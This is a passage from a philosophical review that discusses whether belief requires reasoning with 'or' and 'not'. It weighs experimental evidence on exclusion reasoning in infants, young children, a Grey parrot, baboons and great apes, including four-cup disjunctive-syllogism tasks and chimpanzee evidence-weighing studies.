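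In his other experiment, Call showed the apes what was in the centre cup, which held the food half the time, and always removed that cup before they chose. How much they preferred the other cup from behind the barrier depended on what the removed cup had held. This counts against the view that apes treat each cup entirely separately, since on that view the contents of one cup should not affect their preference for another. But it doesn't establish deduction, because an ape that kept track of a single piece of food would stop looking for it elsewhere once it had seen it in the centre cup, without needing an "or".

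Rescorla extends his criticism of Chrysippus to experiments of this kind. A map with probabilities offers a simple explanation of success with two cups. Each cup starts with a probability of one half, and clearly seeing that one is empty lowers its probability to 0 and raises the other's to 1. The ape becomes certain, as it would by deduction. A test that showed certainty about the remaining cup would therefore be consistent with Rescorla's explanation, although it would count against the idea that the ape still thinks "maybe".

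### Whether the dog meets the condition

If Bermúdez is right about the dog, it is debatable whether "present" and "absent" differ in logical form or only in meaning, as it was with the signals that a pain is starting or ending. Madva treats the difference between those signals as one of logical form, so he would probably say the same here. If "absent" is a negation, as *Animal Reasoning* maintains, the dog meets the requirement even if logical form covers only words such as "not". The most important question is how widely the dog can use the pattern. It has little more than a habit if it excludes alternatives only with one pair of contraries and only at crossroads. If it can do so with many pairs and in new situations, it is responding to something that those situations share, and logical form is a good candidate.

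Rescorla's account is a harder case for Madva. On his account, human propositional attitudes have logical form and take part in deductive reasoning that is sensitive to that form, but the dog makes its inference without either feature. Metapsychology's *The Philosophy of Animal Minds*, a review of Lurz's collection, describes the structure of the dog's maps as cartographic rather than logical or sentential.

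This doesn't settle the matter, because Madva asks how a state responds, not how it is built. He allows that even implicit attitudes might have a map-like structure. Tyler Burge, who denies that perception has logical connectives, argues that some animals make deductive inferences and so have propositional thoughts. Aguilera (2018) replies in *Why the Content of Animal Thought cannot be Propositional* that the ability to draw inferences does not guarantee that their thoughts have propositional structure. Madva could accept her point and still say that the animals are sensitive to logical form, provided their inferences vary with it.

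It would be natural to say that the dog with the map believes its quarry went right. This state guides the dog's running, changes when the dog picks up new information, and is mistaken if the quarry went left. The theory's vocabulary is weaker evidence of belief. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines a subjective probability as a measure of how strongly an agent believes something, but scientists also use such probabilities to model how the visual system works out the shape of a surface, and few people would say that the visual system has beliefs.

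The dog with the map is probably a counterexample to the claim that belief requires "not" and "or". Madva could insist that the dog believes nothing, but that would exclude animals for the sort of reason he criticises in others. He would do better to rely on his broader notion of logical form. Camp's maps have logical form in that sense, since they distinguish a hare north of a stream from a stream north of a hare.

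The broader notion also covers many perceptions, so it needs a further restriction. One option is to require sensitivity in how a state is used. Suppose the dog's map puts the quarry on the right road, and the dog remembers a flooded ford on that road. It cuts across a field to get ahead of the quarry. If it had remembered the flood on the left road, it would have run straight down the right one. Its state about the quarry then combines with its memory of the ford according to where it places each of them. As Crane argued, perceptions do not combine in this way to produce further perceptions. This condition would let the dog have beliefs without an "or" or a "not", while still distinguishing those beliefs from what it merely sees and smells.

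## Infants and young children: when reasoning with "or" and "not" begins

A fifteen-month-old who sees an adult lower a toy into one of two buckets will usually go to that bucket to get it. We would naturally say she believes the toy is there. But if she cannot yet reason with "or" and "not", and belief requires such reasoning, then she has no beliefs about the toy at all. If that seems absurd, we should conclude that belief does not require such reasoning. This objection matters more to Madva than it would to Davidson, because Madva wants to grant that infants have beliefs.

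Feiman, Mody and Carey (2022), in *The development of reasoning by exclusion in infancy*, divide reasoning by exclusion into two abilities. A child needs something like "not" to stop considering a bucket because it is empty. She also needs something like "or" to become more confident about the other bucket, because she must have linked the two so that evidence about one bucket is also evidence about the other.

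### Four cups

Mody and Carey began with a version of the two-cup task that used buckets. The 24 toddlers, aged 23 months, went to the correct bucket on 78.5% of trials. But they might only have been avoiding the empty bucket, or treating each bucket as a separate possibility.

To test for something more, Mody and Carey hid two stickers in four cups, one in either A or B and the other in either C or D. The experimenter put a hand into both cups of a pair behind a screen, so the child knew that one of them held a sticker but not which. A second experimenter then chose a cup, say A, and found it empty, and the child chose next. B was now certain to hold a sticker, while C and D each had an even chance. The round ended when someone found a sticker, so the child had a reason to choose well the first time.

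A child who only avoids the empty cup, or who thinks "maybe B, maybe C, maybe D", has no reason to prefer B to C or D and will pick it about a third of the time. She will favour B only if she has connected it with A.

The 96 children were in four age groups of 24. The 2.5-year-olds chose the certain cup on 36% of trials, no better than chance. The figure was 58% for 3-year-olds, 64% for 4-year-olds and 76% for 5-year-olds, all above chance. The children chose the empty cup only three times in 384 trials, so even the youngest could rule it out.

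Misunderstanding the game does not fully explain why the youngest children failed. In training rounds with three cups, the experimenter hid one sticker in a single cup and another in one of the remaining two. The 2.5-year-olds chose the single cup 47% of the time, which was above chance. They could apparently follow two hidings and had some preference for the cup that was certain to hold a sticker. They did worse when they had to work out for themselves which cup that was.

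Mody and Carey accept that the older children may have thought only that cup B was more likely to hold a sticker, as Rescorla's probabilistic account allows. They reply that these children chose B about as often as they had chosen the single cup in training, when they needed no inference. This does not rule out Rescorla's account, under which the children would also be certain that B held a sticker once A was clearly empty. But on either explanation the child connects A with B, which is more than avoiding an empty cup requires.

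### One possibility at a time

Brian Leahy and Susan Carey have since proposed that most 3-year-olds do not make this connection. On their account, a young child who does not know which of two cups holds a prize imagines it going into one of them and takes this to be a fact rather than just a possibility. Leahy, Huemer and colleagues call this a "minimal representation of possibility" (*Minimal representations of possibility at age 3*, 2022).

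The account changes how we should read the four-cup results. Suppose a child sees that A is empty and takes B to hold a sticker. She has also imagined the other sticker in C and takes that to be a fact. B and C seem equally good to her, so she should choose B half the time, not a third of the time. The 3-year-olds' 58% is well above a third but not far above a half. In a 2022 paper with Feiman, Mody and Carey therefore no longer count the result as evidence that children under four use "or".

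Leahy and colleagues tested the account in three studies, each with 24 three-year-olds. The children played online with pictures of three chests. One coin went into a single chest, and another went into one of the other two.

- When the children could pick one chest, they picked the single chest about 62% of the time.
- When they had to throw one chest away and could keep what was in the others, they threw away one of the pair about 89% of the time.
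- In the last study, they threw away a chest and then picked one of the remaining two. If the single chest and one of the pair remained, they picked the single chest only about 51% of the time.

The throwing-away results show that the children were not choosing sides at random or tracking only one coin. But they did not prefer the single chest in the last study, as they should have if they had understood that the remaining chest of the pair only *might* hold a coin. One boy pointed to the single chest and one of the pair, said that a coin had gone into each, and concluded that he should throw away the third.

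The account predicts 50% in the picking game, and the children did slightly better. Leahy and colleagues suggest that about a fifth of them did understand that the coin might be in either chest of the pair. If these children always chose the single chest and the rest chose it half the time, the average would be 60%. The spread of individual scores fits this mixture well.

Other tasks show a similar pattern. If someone drops a reward into a tube that forks at the bottom, children of two and a half usually put a hand under only one exit and miss the reward about half the time. They do not consistently cover both exits until about age four. Leahy also designed a game that put less strain on memory by letting children see every channel a marble might roll down. Older 2-year-olds and 3-year-olds did no better than in the games with hidden prizes.

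### Easier games and younger successes

Gautam, Suddendorf and Redshaw (2020), in *When can young children reason about an exclusive disjunction?*, raised a different concern about the four-cup task, that a child who sees an adult open cup A might simply keep searching in that pair. They tested 100 children, 25 in each age group. A puppet snake hid the stickers, and the cups in each pair matched in colour. In one condition, the child saw that a cup was empty, as before. In the other, the snake found a sticker and took it away. The other cup in that pair must then be empty, so the child should switch to the other pair.

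| Age | Original task: chose the certain cup | Puppet, cup shown empty: chose the certain cup | Puppet, sticker taken: switched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 36% | 72% | 54% |
| 3 years | 58% | 76% | 60% |
| 4 years | 64% | 80% | 74% |
| 5 years | 76% | 82% | 98% |
| Chance | 33% | 33% | 67% |

The younger children did well when they saw an empty cup, but only the 5-year-olds beat chance when the snake took a sticker. The others did not systematically search in the pair the snake had visited, as Gautam and colleagues had expected. They suggest that younger children take "a sticker is in A or B" to allow a sticker in both. On this inclusive reading, an empty A still means that B has a sticker, but a sticker in A leaves open whether B has one too. If so, the children reasoned correctly from a different premise from the experimenter's, which would count as sensitivity to logical form.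 But Gautam and colleagues allow that the children may just have been uncertain about the pairs, and better at confirming a possibility than at ruling one out.

The 72% for the youngest group is also well above the 50% that Leahy and Carey's account predicts. Leahy, Huemer and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in *Do older 2-year-olds deploy explicit possibility concepts in action planning?* (2026). Older 2-year-olds again did well with four containers, but not with three, although that game is simpler and also requires a child to distinguish where a reward is from where it might be. With more trials, their success with four containers faded too. Gautam's data may show the same decline, since 21 of the 25 youngest children chose correctly on the first trial but only 15 did on the next, though this drop was not statistically significant. The 2026 study makes it less likely that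 the puppet had revealed an ability that the original task concealed.

Language may also help. In *Language facilitates 2.5-year-olds reasoning by the disjunctive syllogism*, 2.5-year-olds did better than the one-third chance level on a version of the four-cup task in which they heard that a cup was empty instead of seeing it. In another game, 73 three-year-olds helped an experimenter get a particular gumball by deciding which of two machines must produce it and which only might. *Three-Year-Old Children Can Reason via Disjunctive Syllogism* reports that they reliably chose the right machine, but a conference abstract on the gumball game, *Three-year-olds Ability to Reason using Disjunctive Syllogism*, describes the ability as only emerging.

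Reasoning with "or" therefore does not appear at a single age. Most 5-year-olds seem to use it in these games. Results for 3-year-olds vary from task to task, and the evidence that 2-year-olds use it when choosing is weak.

### Ruling out an empty bucket

Reasoning with "not" seems to begin earlier than reasoning with "or". Feiman and colleagues used the two-bucket task, which doesn't test for "or", to find out when infants stop searching a place they have just seen is empty.

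They first tested 24 infants aged 14 months and 24 aged 17 months. The experimenter hid a toy in one of two buckets, then turned the empty one upside down, shook it and showed the infant the inside. The 14-month-olds went to the correct bucket on 44% of trials and the 17-month-olds on 51%, and neither rate differed from chance. So about half the time, they searched the bucket they had just seen was empty.

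One possible reason is that the experimenter had handled only the empty bucket, which may have held the infants' attention. In the next experiment, she lifted both buckets without showing what was in the other one. The 17-month-olds chose correctly on 69% of trials, but 15-month-olds were still at chance (49.5%). In a further experiment, 15-month-olds could see which hand held the toy as it went down towards a bucket, and they chose correctly on 72% of trials. So they wanted the toy, could remember where it was and could get it, and failed only when they had to infer its location from the empty bucket. Together with earlier studies of older toddlers, these results suggest that success is fragile at 17 months and robust by 20 months.

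Feiman and colleagues found a similar progression with a machine that lit up when certain blocks were placed on it. Infants saw two blocks turn it on together, and then saw one of them fail alone. The sensible next step was to try the other block. The 19-month-olds (28 infants) tried it on 65% of trials and the 17-month-olds (36 infants) on 60%. The 15-month-olds (36 infants) did so on 53%, no better than chance. The 15- and 17-month-olds did not differ significantly from each other, so this experiment is weaker evidence of a change between those ages.

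The similar ages matter because the tasks share little except their structure. One is about where a toy is, and the other is about what a block can do. An ability that works for both is more like a general "not" than a habit of avoiding empty buckets. Still, two special-purpose abilities could develop at about the same time by coincidence. Feiman and colleagues say it would be better evidence if the children who succeed at one task also tended to succeed at the other. They also note that exclusion does not require full negation, since a child only has to treat "empty" and "has the toy in it" as contraries, as Bermúdez's dog does with "absent" and "present".

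### What infants look at

Experiments that record where infants look suggest that both abilities begin earlier. In 2018, Nicolò Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues showed infants of 12 and 19 months a film of two objects, such as a snake and a ball, whose tops looked identical. A screen rose and hid the objects. A cup went behind it and came out holding one of them, with only the top showing, so the infants could not tell which it was. Then the snake came out from behind the screen and went back. An adult would conclude that the ball was in the cup. In a control film, infants saw which object the cup had picked up, so they had nothing to work out.

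Infants looked longer when the film ended inconsistently, for instance with a snake in the cup. This alone is weak evidence, because it happened with both films, and an infant who merely remembered one snake and one ball might be puzzled by a second snake. Better evidence comes from the moment the snake appeared from behind the screen, when infants' pupils widened more than in the control film and they shifted their gaze to the cup more often, as if working out what was in it. These signs also predicted how long they looked at the inconsistent ending.

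Feiman and colleagues accept that the infants made an inference, but offer a simpler account of it. The infant remembers a snake and a ball. She sees something in the cup but does not wonder what it is. When the snake appears, the ball is the only remembered object she has not located, and the object in the cup is the only visible one she has not identified, so she matches them. She never considers that the snake might be in the cup, so she does not need "or" or "not". This explanation does not work for the bucket task, which has one toy and two places, or for the machine.

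In the later paper *Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world*, Cesana-Arlotti, Kovács and Téglás (2020) argue that infants can identify a hidden object by elimination and then learn which object someone prefers. They also reply to Leahy and Carey. Suppose an infant guesses which of two objects is hidden, and guesses again at random if the evidence contradicts her. Her first guess will be right half the time, and so will any second guess, so she will end up right 75% of the time. The person would then seem to choose a different object one time in four. Earlier research suggests that such inconsistency stops infants from attributing a preference, but the infants in this study did attribute one.

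The calculation assumes that an infant whose guess has just failed may guess the same thing again. If she avoids the failed guess, only one object is left and her next guess will always be right. The 2.5-year-olds in the four-cup task hardly ever returned to an empty cup, so the assumption would be too pessimistic for them. It may suit infants of 14 or 15 months better, since they often did return to the empty bucket. But if an infant in the preference study can reliably discard a failed guess, she already has something like "not" at an age when infants show no sign of it in the bucket task.

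Wang and Cesana-Arlotti (2025), in *Core Logic*, report three preregistered experiments on a more complicated inference. Participants watched a physical event with more than one possible outcome, then saw how an agent behaved. They could work out what the agent preferred by ruling out the outcomes that would have made the agent irrational. Adults did so in the first experiment. In the second, 14-month-olds were surprised when the agent went against the preference, and the third ruled out the possibility that they were only reacting to something new. Matching one remembered object to one visible object is a less natural explanation here, because the infant has to combine what could have happened with what a sensible agent would do. However, surprise at the agent's later behaviour shows what the infant expected but is only indirect evidence of how she came to expect it.

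Eye movements also suggest that toddlers reason by elimination when they learn words. Adults who hear an unfamiliar word while looking at an unfamiliar object often glance at a familiar object beside it and then look back, as if ruling out the familiar one. According to The Sector's *Toddlers learn to reason logically before they learn to speak* (2023), Kinga Anna Bohus and her colleagues found this pattern in 19-month-olds, with no relevant difference between monolingual and bilingual toddlers. Bohus concludes that the reasoning does not depend on linguistic knowledge, but the comparison cannot establish that, because both groups were already learning a language.

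Cesana-Arlotti and Halberda (2024), in *A Continuity in Logical Development*, studied 36 toddlers aged 2.3 to 3.2 years. The toddlers considered and rejected alternatives when learning a word, learning a fact about a person and finding the winner of a race, although many children of this age fail to prefer the certain cup.

### Reconciling the two bodies of evidence

The conflict may arise because looking demands less than choosing. An infant may understand that there are two possibilities but be unable to use this to plan what to do. *Thinking about possibilities* mentions further work by Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues in which 14-month-olds' pupil responses suggested that they had two incompatible possibilities in mind at once. If they did, Leahy and Carey's account cannot describe everything that infants represent, though it could still describe what young children act on.

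But anyone who explains these failures by planning has to identify what the failed tasks demand beyond making a choice. The 15-month-olds chose the right bucket when they had seen where the toy went, although they had to remember the location, walk over and pick a side, just as in the task they failed. In the marble game, older children did no better when everything was visible.

Alternatively, infants may be making more limited inferences. Feiman and colleagues describe forms of negation that work only inside one mental process. For example, the system that tracks objects might signal a mismatch between what an infant expected and what she saw, without giving her a "not" that she could use elsewhere. This could explain why infants succeed in tasks that use films of objects before they can draw a conclusion from an empty bucket. It is a less convincing explanation of how toddlers ruled out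 alternatives among words, people and runners.

Leahy and Carey's account is the best explanation of how 3-year-olds choose, because it predicted the difference between throwing a chest away and picking one. It explains less about infants, since a 14-month-old who searches in an empty bucket has trouble with something more basic than keeping two possibilities in mind. The choice tasks and the eye movements may well reveal different abilities, with only the more flexible one developing slowly.

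### Three replies to the objection

If 12-month-olds do reason with "or" and "not", the objection doesn't apply to them, but it still applies to younger infants. Feiman and colleagues mention experiments in which an adult dropped crackers one by one into two buckets. Infants of 10 and 12 months went to the bucket with more crackers, as long as neither held more than three. People will still want to say that these infants had a belief about the crackers, whether or not they can reason with "or".

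Madva could reply that a weaker form of sensitivity is enough. On his broad notion of logical form, it matters which thing is in which place, so an infant may qualify if she responds differently to a toy in the left bucket and a toy in the right one. The bucket task doesn't quite show this, because an infant could also choose the bucket she last saw with the toy through co-occurrence learning. A better test would compare a toy going into a bucket with a toy coming out, since both events pair the same two things. The puppet experiment included a similar comparison. Children of two and a half and older hardly ever searched in a cup from which the snake had just taken a sticker, though the snake and the sticker had both been there. Children of that age therefore seem to meet the weaker condition, but the experiments on exclusion don't show whether infants do.

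The 15-month-olds also raise a difficulty for this reply. They went to the empty bucket half the time, which may mean that they ignored the difference between "the toy is here" and "the toy is not here", or only that they had no definite belief about where the toy was. In the experiment where they did know where it was, they were never shown that the bucket they expected to hold the toy was empty. An experimenter could let an infant see the toy go into the left bucket, secretly remove it, and then show her that this bucket is empty. If she went on searching there as often as before, her state would resemble the uncorrectable Madeleine's, and we would have more reason to doubt that it was a belief.

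Someone else might reply that infants lack beliefs in the full sense. This reply is consistent, and Davidson would have agreed with it, but it has strange results. If belief requires "not", a child might acquire her first belief about a toy at about 17 months, although she had been finding toys in much the same way for months. If belief requires the "or" of the four-cup task, many talkative 3-year-olds believe nothing, even though younger children can work out which pretend cup is empty. Since Madva wants infants to have beliefs, he has little reason to accept this reply.

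The remaining reply is that belief does not require the connectives. Leahy and colleagues assume this when they say that the 3-year-old in their game "has a belief about each prize's location" but does not use the concept of possibility. Her behaviour supports them. She takes one coin to be in the single chest and the other to be in a particular chest of the pair, so she throws away the third chest to keep both coins. If she had imagined the second coin in the other chest of the pair, she would have thrown away a different one. Her beliefs about where the two coins are combine to produce a sensible action. She needs some way of representing a chest as empty, but she does not need "or". Her case counts against requiring both connectives for belief, and gives no reason to doubt that she has beliefs.

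## A parrot, monkeys and chimpanzees: excluding alternatives and changing one's mind

Children begin to say "or" at about three, roughly the age at which they start to do better than chance on the four-cup task. Perhaps learning the word helps them. If an animal without such a word passed, the result would count against that explanation, and Madva would have better grounds for crediting animals with beliefs that respond to logical form.

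*Logical reasoning by a Grey parrot?* (Pepperberg, Gray and colleagues, 2018) describes one that did. Griffin, a Grey parrot who was 20 when the tests began, can name objects, colours and shapes in English and ask for things, but he knows no word for "not", "or", "and" or "if". Behind a screen, two people each hid half a cashew, one half in each of two pairs of metal cups. One of them showed Griffin an empty cup, covered it again and touched all four cups, so that the last one touched would not stand out. Griffin then uncovered a cup with his beak.

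Griffin chose the cup that was certain to hold a nut on 15 of 16 trials, and on 13 and 15 of 16 in two later rounds, or about 90% overall. The 5-year-olds in Mody and Carey's study chose correctly on 76% of trials. In the simpler three-cup game, which requires no inference, Griffin took the certain cup on 33 of 40 trials, and on all 20 when he played again two and a half years later. Leahy and Carey's account of young children predicts 50%, so it does not fit him.

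Griffin had already done about 60 trials of the four-cup task and failed, because he favoured a colour that earlier experiments had rewarded or because an injured foot made it hard to reach one side. He might have learned a simple rule during those trials, to take the cup next to the empty one.

Pepperberg and colleagues tested for this with "gambling" trials. In one kind, they hid a nut on one side only and showed Griffin an empty cup on the other side. If he had been following the rule, he would have chosen the cup next to the empty one, but he never did in eight trials. He chose the side with the nut six times and the empty cup twice. In the other kind, they hid a nut on one side and a Skittle on the other, then showed him an empty cup on the nut's side. He could choose a certain nut or an even chance of the Skittle, a sweet he loves and seldom gets. He gambled on five of eight trials,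 though on two of those five the experimenters had secretly put sweets in both cups.

So the simple rule does not explain his success. He made five errors on the 48 standard trials, and in four of them he chose the cup he had just seen was empty. Pepperberg and colleagues suspect that he had trouble ignoring a cup that someone had just handled.

Pepperberg and colleagues say that the results are compatible with a parrot who has the concepts "or" and "not", but they also offer a simpler explanation. Griffin could keep a separate mental model of each pair of cups, cross off a cup when he sees it is empty, and raise the probability that the other cup in the pair holds food. Crossing off a cup does not require a concept of "not" that he could use for anything else. This explanation is close to Rescorla's account of the dog at the crossroads, and Griffin's unusually good visual memory would help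 him do it. They suggest testing whether he could learn that one sign means food on the left and that anything other than that sign means food on the right. His scores show what is possible for a parrot, but he is a single bird with two decades of training and may not be typical.

### Baboons and great apes with four cups

Ferrigno, Huang and Cantlon (2021) changed the task for olive baboons to make it more like foraging. The baboon itself searched one of the four cups, then chose again from the other three. Only four of the nine baboons passed the preliminary tests. Susan Carey cites the study to illustrate that, outside the great apes, half or more of the animals in such experiments often fail even after hundreds of training trials.

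Jones and Call (2025), in *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task*, report that after finding a cup empty, the four baboons as a group chose its partner more often than chance. Three did so individually, but only two beat the 50% that Leahy and Carey's account predicts. When the first cup held food, its partner had to be empty, so the baboon should have switched to the other pair. The three successful baboons did so exactly at chance.

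*Do Monkeys and Young Children Understand Exclusive "Or" Relations?* objects that these baboons inferred B when A was false, but did not infer that B was false when A was true. The younger children showed the same pattern with the puppet. An inclusive "or" is enough for the first inference, the disjunctive syllogism. But each pair had held only one piece of food, so a baboon that understood this could have drawn both conclusions.

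Chimpanzees did the opposite when Jan Engelmann and colleagues (2022) gave the four-cup task to ones who had already passed with two cups. After seeing an empty cup, they chose the other cup in that pair on 48% of trials. After seeing the experimenter remove a cup with food in it, they switched pairs on 85% of trials. Engelmann and colleagues think that chimpanzees update probabilities but have no concept of certainty.

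Leahy and Carey's account also fits these figures fairly well. It again predicts 50% after an empty cup. If a chimpanzee sees one of the two pieces of food taken away, its only remaining guess is in the other pair, so it should usually switch.

Jones and Call gave both versions of the task to 19 apes: eight bonobos, six chimpanzees, three gorillas and two orangutans. As a group, the apes changed their choices slightly according to what the first cup held. One five-year-old orangutan did much better. When she made the first search herself, she switched pairs on only 8% of trials after finding the first cup empty, but on about 90% after finding food.

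The orangutan might have been following a simple rule of switching pairs after finding food and staying with the same pair after finding none. To test this, Jones and Call sometimes put both pieces of food in the same pair of cups, so that an ape that found food there should stay. The orangutan always began with the correct pair but sometimes switched away from it, as the rule predicts. Six chimpanzees in Edinburgh who had not taken part in the first experiment often made the same mistake. Jones and Call conclude that great apes cannot solve the four-cup task by disjunctive syllogism, though they allow that mixing the two kinds of trial may have overloaded the apes.

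| Subjects | Chose the empty cup's partner | Switched pairs after food was removed or found |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 33% | 67% |
| Griffin | 90% | Not tested |
| Engelmann's chimpanzees | 48% | 85% |
| Jones and Call: 19 apes, experimenter removes first cup | 40% | 69% |
| Jones and Call: six Edinburgh chimpanzees, both versions | about 50% | about 25% |

The results in the last column don't support a general claim about what chimpanzees can do. The Edinburgh chimpanzees usually stayed with a pair whose food was already gone, while Engelmann's rarely did. Training, memory, age and the company of other apes have little to do with logic, but all could contribute to this difference.

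### A sign for "not"

In the cup tasks, "not" is used only to rule out a place. Dautriche, Buccola and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence for compositionality in baboons (Papio papio)*, asked whether baboons could learn a more general operation that turns "blue" into "not blue", and then apply it to other things.

In their first experiment, 24 Guinea baboons used touch screens in their enclosure. A baboon saw a cue, such as a yellow circle, and then chose between two coloured shapes. In the positive condition, a yellow cue meant that yellow objects earned food. In the negative condition, it meant that objects of any other colour earned food. In the arbitrary condition, it meant that one particular shape earned food, whatever its colour.

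The baboons needed an average of 17 blocks of 16 trials to learn the positive condition, 53 for the negative and 87 for the arbitrary. At first they tended to pick whatever looked like the cue, which put them at a disadvantage in the negative condition, but they still learned it faster than the arbitrary one. This suggests that the contrast between the cue and the correct objects helped them. But each set had only two colours, so "not yellow" always meant purple. A yellow cue may just have drawn attention to colour, which was relevant in the negative condition and irrelevant in the arbitrary one.

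In the second experiment, the baboons had to interpret a sign made of four white crosses. When a shape appeared alone, they had to choose the same shape, but when the crosses surrounded it, they had to choose a different one. They learned this for two shapes, then for a third, and then did the same with colours. Finally, with a new colour, Dautriche and colleagues reversed the rule, so that the crosses meant "same" and their absence meant "different".

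Only six baboons completed the experiment as planned. They took an average of 72 blocks to learn the new shape under the old rule but 226 to learn the new colour under the reversed rule, and three never learned the new colour within the limit of 4,000 trials. Dautriche and colleagues conclude that the baboons had most likely learned to treat the crosses as a kind of negation. They also consider a simpler explanation. The reversed rule may be harder for any baboon, including one that has never seen the crosses, because baboons like to choose look-alikes and a plain cue has no mark to discourage them under that rule.

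A later, stricter study involving two of the same researchers tested baboons with shapes and colours they had never seen (Reboul, Claidière and colleagues 2025, *Testing semantic compositionality in baboons (Papio papio) through relearning and generalization*). It used new items because someone who understands "not" can use it with a word she has only just learned. In one experiment, a plain sample meant "match the colour", and two added lines meant "match the shape instead". Eleven of 22 baboons learned this, after an average of 75 blocks of 64 trials. Given new items, they tended to match by colour whether the lines were there or not. In another experiment, little stars meant "choose a different colour", and the baboons performed at chance with new items.

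These failures are weaker evidence that the baboons didn't understand "not" than they may seem. With the new colours, the baboons were also at chance when there were no stars and they only had to choose the *same* colour. Baboons have extended matching rules to new items in other experiments, so something about this task must have prevented them from doing so here, and it would also have hidden any understanding of negation.

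Reboul and colleagues finished by repeating the earlier approach, which measures how quickly baboons learn with new items. All five baboons for whom the rule stayed the same learned the third set, while none of the seven for whom it was reversed did so within 90 blocks. The crosses and lines evidently had some influence beyond the particular pictures the baboons had memorised. But neither study taught any baboons the reversed rule from the start, which would test whether it is simply harder. Reboul and colleagues list four possible explanations, from a real but fragile grasp of the rule to rote memory helped by a familiar sign, and say that they cannot decide between them from their data.

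### Preparing for two possibilities

If Leahy and Carey's account applies to apes, then apes should not prepare for two possibilities at once. The forked-tube experiment seems to support this. As Pepperberg and colleagues describe it, chimpanzees and orangutans who tried to catch a falling reward nearly always held a hand under only one exit. Only one ape covered both exits in any of the first twelve trials, and others learned to do so only after many more trials.

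However, catching things with two hands may not come naturally to apes. In 2023, Engelmann and colleagues gave chimpanzees the more familiar problem of defending two pieces of food from a human competitor. In one condition, the chimpanzee could tell which piece the human would try to steal. In the other, it could be either piece. The chimpanzees were more likely to protect both pieces when either was at risk.

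A chimpanzee that had settled on one guess would have had no reason to protect the other piece. But a chimpanzee could have guarded both without thinking "this one or that one", by worrying about each piece separately.

Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, tested how much chimpanzees trusted a guess they had already made. A chimpanzee chose one of two cups and, before seeing inside, could exchange it for a smaller but certain piece of food. The chimpanzees accepted the exchange more often when they had not seen where the food went. They seem to have treated their choice as a guess that might be wrong.

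Jones and Call then showed the chimpanzees what was in the cup they had *not* chosen. They took the smaller piece of food more often if that cup had held food than if it had been empty. They cannot have been avoiding an empty cup, because the cup they had seen into was no longer on offer. Their confidence in one cup depended on what was in the other, which is what would happen if they had reasoned by disjunctive syllogism, but also if they had merely assigned the two cups probabilities that add up to one.

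### Weighing and undermining evidence

A chimpanzee may therefore be unable to pass the four-cup task and still be good at adjusting its confidence. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues examined this ability in chimpanzees at the Ngamba Island sanctuary in Uganda. The chimpanzees received a clue about which box held food and chose a box. They then received a clue that favoured a different box and could choose again.

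Seeing food through a box's window is strong evidence that the box contains food, while hearing something rattle inside is weaker evidence. The chimpanzees tended to change their minds when the second clue was stronger than the first and to keep their original choice when it was weaker. They also distinguished new evidence from repeated evidence. This is difficult to explain by co-occurrence learning, in which each repetition should strengthen the link between the box and food.

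Schleihauf and colleagues also undermined evidence they had already given the chimpanzees. For instance, a chimpanzee might learn that a stone had made the rattling noise, or that the food in the window was only a picture. The chimpanzees then relied less on the discredited clue.

This is harder than preferring strong clues to weak ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that seeing food in a box makes that box ten times as likely as the other to hold the food, and that hearing a rattle makes it three times as likely. A chimpanzee sees food in the left box and hears a rattle in the right one. The odds are 10 to 3 in favour of the left, a probability of about 77%. The chimpanzee then discovers that the food on the left was a picture. Without that clue, the odds are 3 to 1 in favour of the right. A chimpanzee that remembered only the 77% would not know how far to lower it. It has to remember,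 in some form, which clue supported which box.

The state that guides the chimpanzee's choice is therefore sensitive to evidence, which is a stricter standard than Madva's. He conjectured that evidence-sensitivity presupposes form-sensitivity. But the experiment did not test for "not" or "or", and the four-cup results give no good reason to think that chimpanzees have them. If chimpanzees lack them, the conjecture is false, at least when "logical form" means the placing of such words. The conjecture could still be true if chimpanzees have them and the cup tasks have failed to reveal it. Failure to demonstrate an ability is weak evidence that it is absent, especially when groups of the same species differ so much.

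One might reply that discounting a clue already requires something like "not". Philosophers distinguish two kinds of counterevidence, or defeaters. A rebutting defeater supports a rival conclusion, as when food appears in the other box. An undercutting defeater removes a clue's support for its conclusion, as the stone does. The chimpanzee can deal with a rebutting defeater by comparing how strongly the clues favour each box, but to deal with the stone it apparently has to recognise that the noise is *not* a sign of food.

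But the animal could also be thinking about causes. It first attributes the noise to food, then to a stone. Once the stone accounts for the noise, the noise is no longer a reason to think there is food. People reason this way too. Someone who sees a wet pavement and thinks it has rained will be less sure once she notices a sprinkler, and she need not think of any sentence containing "not". Call's experiments with shaken cups suggest that apes already understand that food causes a rattle, so this explanation does not require us to attribute a new ability to them.

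On this account, chimpanzees would still be sensitive to logical form in Madva's broad sense, since they distinguish food that makes a noise from a stone that makes the same noise. His conjecture would then be true but not very informative, because any creature that can weigh evidence has to notice what the evidence is about. His remark that a form-insensitive state could respond only to a very narrow range of "evidence" may also be wrong. The range is not narrow if a state can, without negation, respond to sights and sounds and be revised in light of where a clue came from, as the chimpanzees' choices were.

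### An inner language or a set of models

Researchers draw very different conclusions from this record, and *Orangutans and chimpanzees show evidence of inferring*, published in 2026, still calls it debatable whether animals infer unseen events as people do. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, in *The Best Game in Town*, are on the optimistic side. They revive Fodor's language of thought and argue that creatures without speech also think in a language-like code. They list six features of such a code:

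- It has separate parts, so that "pink" can be removed from "pink square" without disturbing "square".
- A part keeps its identity in different roles, as "John" does in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John".
- It applies predicates to subjects, and the result is true or false.
- It has symbols for "not", "and", "or" and "if".
- Its contents are readily available for inference.
- It can represent an abstract category, such as bottles, without representing any particular shape or colour.

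Quilty-Dunn and colleagues argue that the six features tend to occur together, so finding some of them in a system makes the others more likely. They do not claim that every language-like code must have all six. They point to evidence of several features in human vision, in infants and in the quick, unreflective thinking of adults. Their evidence for logical symbols in animals comes mainly from the cup tasks.

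Carey accepts that object perception and visual memory have some of these features, but she finds no convincing evidence of logical connectives in thought without language. She argues that passing the two-cup task does not require them, and that with three or four cups, chimpanzees do no better than children of two and a half. Human infants who fail the two-cup task at 15 months know no word for "not", while those who pass at 17 months may already understand one. She also describes an experiment in which 14-month-olds watched someone reach for objects. The infants came to expect the person to choose the ball if the person always did so, but they did not learn the pattern if the person always chose whatever was *not* the ball. Pepperberg and colleagues propose a similar test for Griffin.

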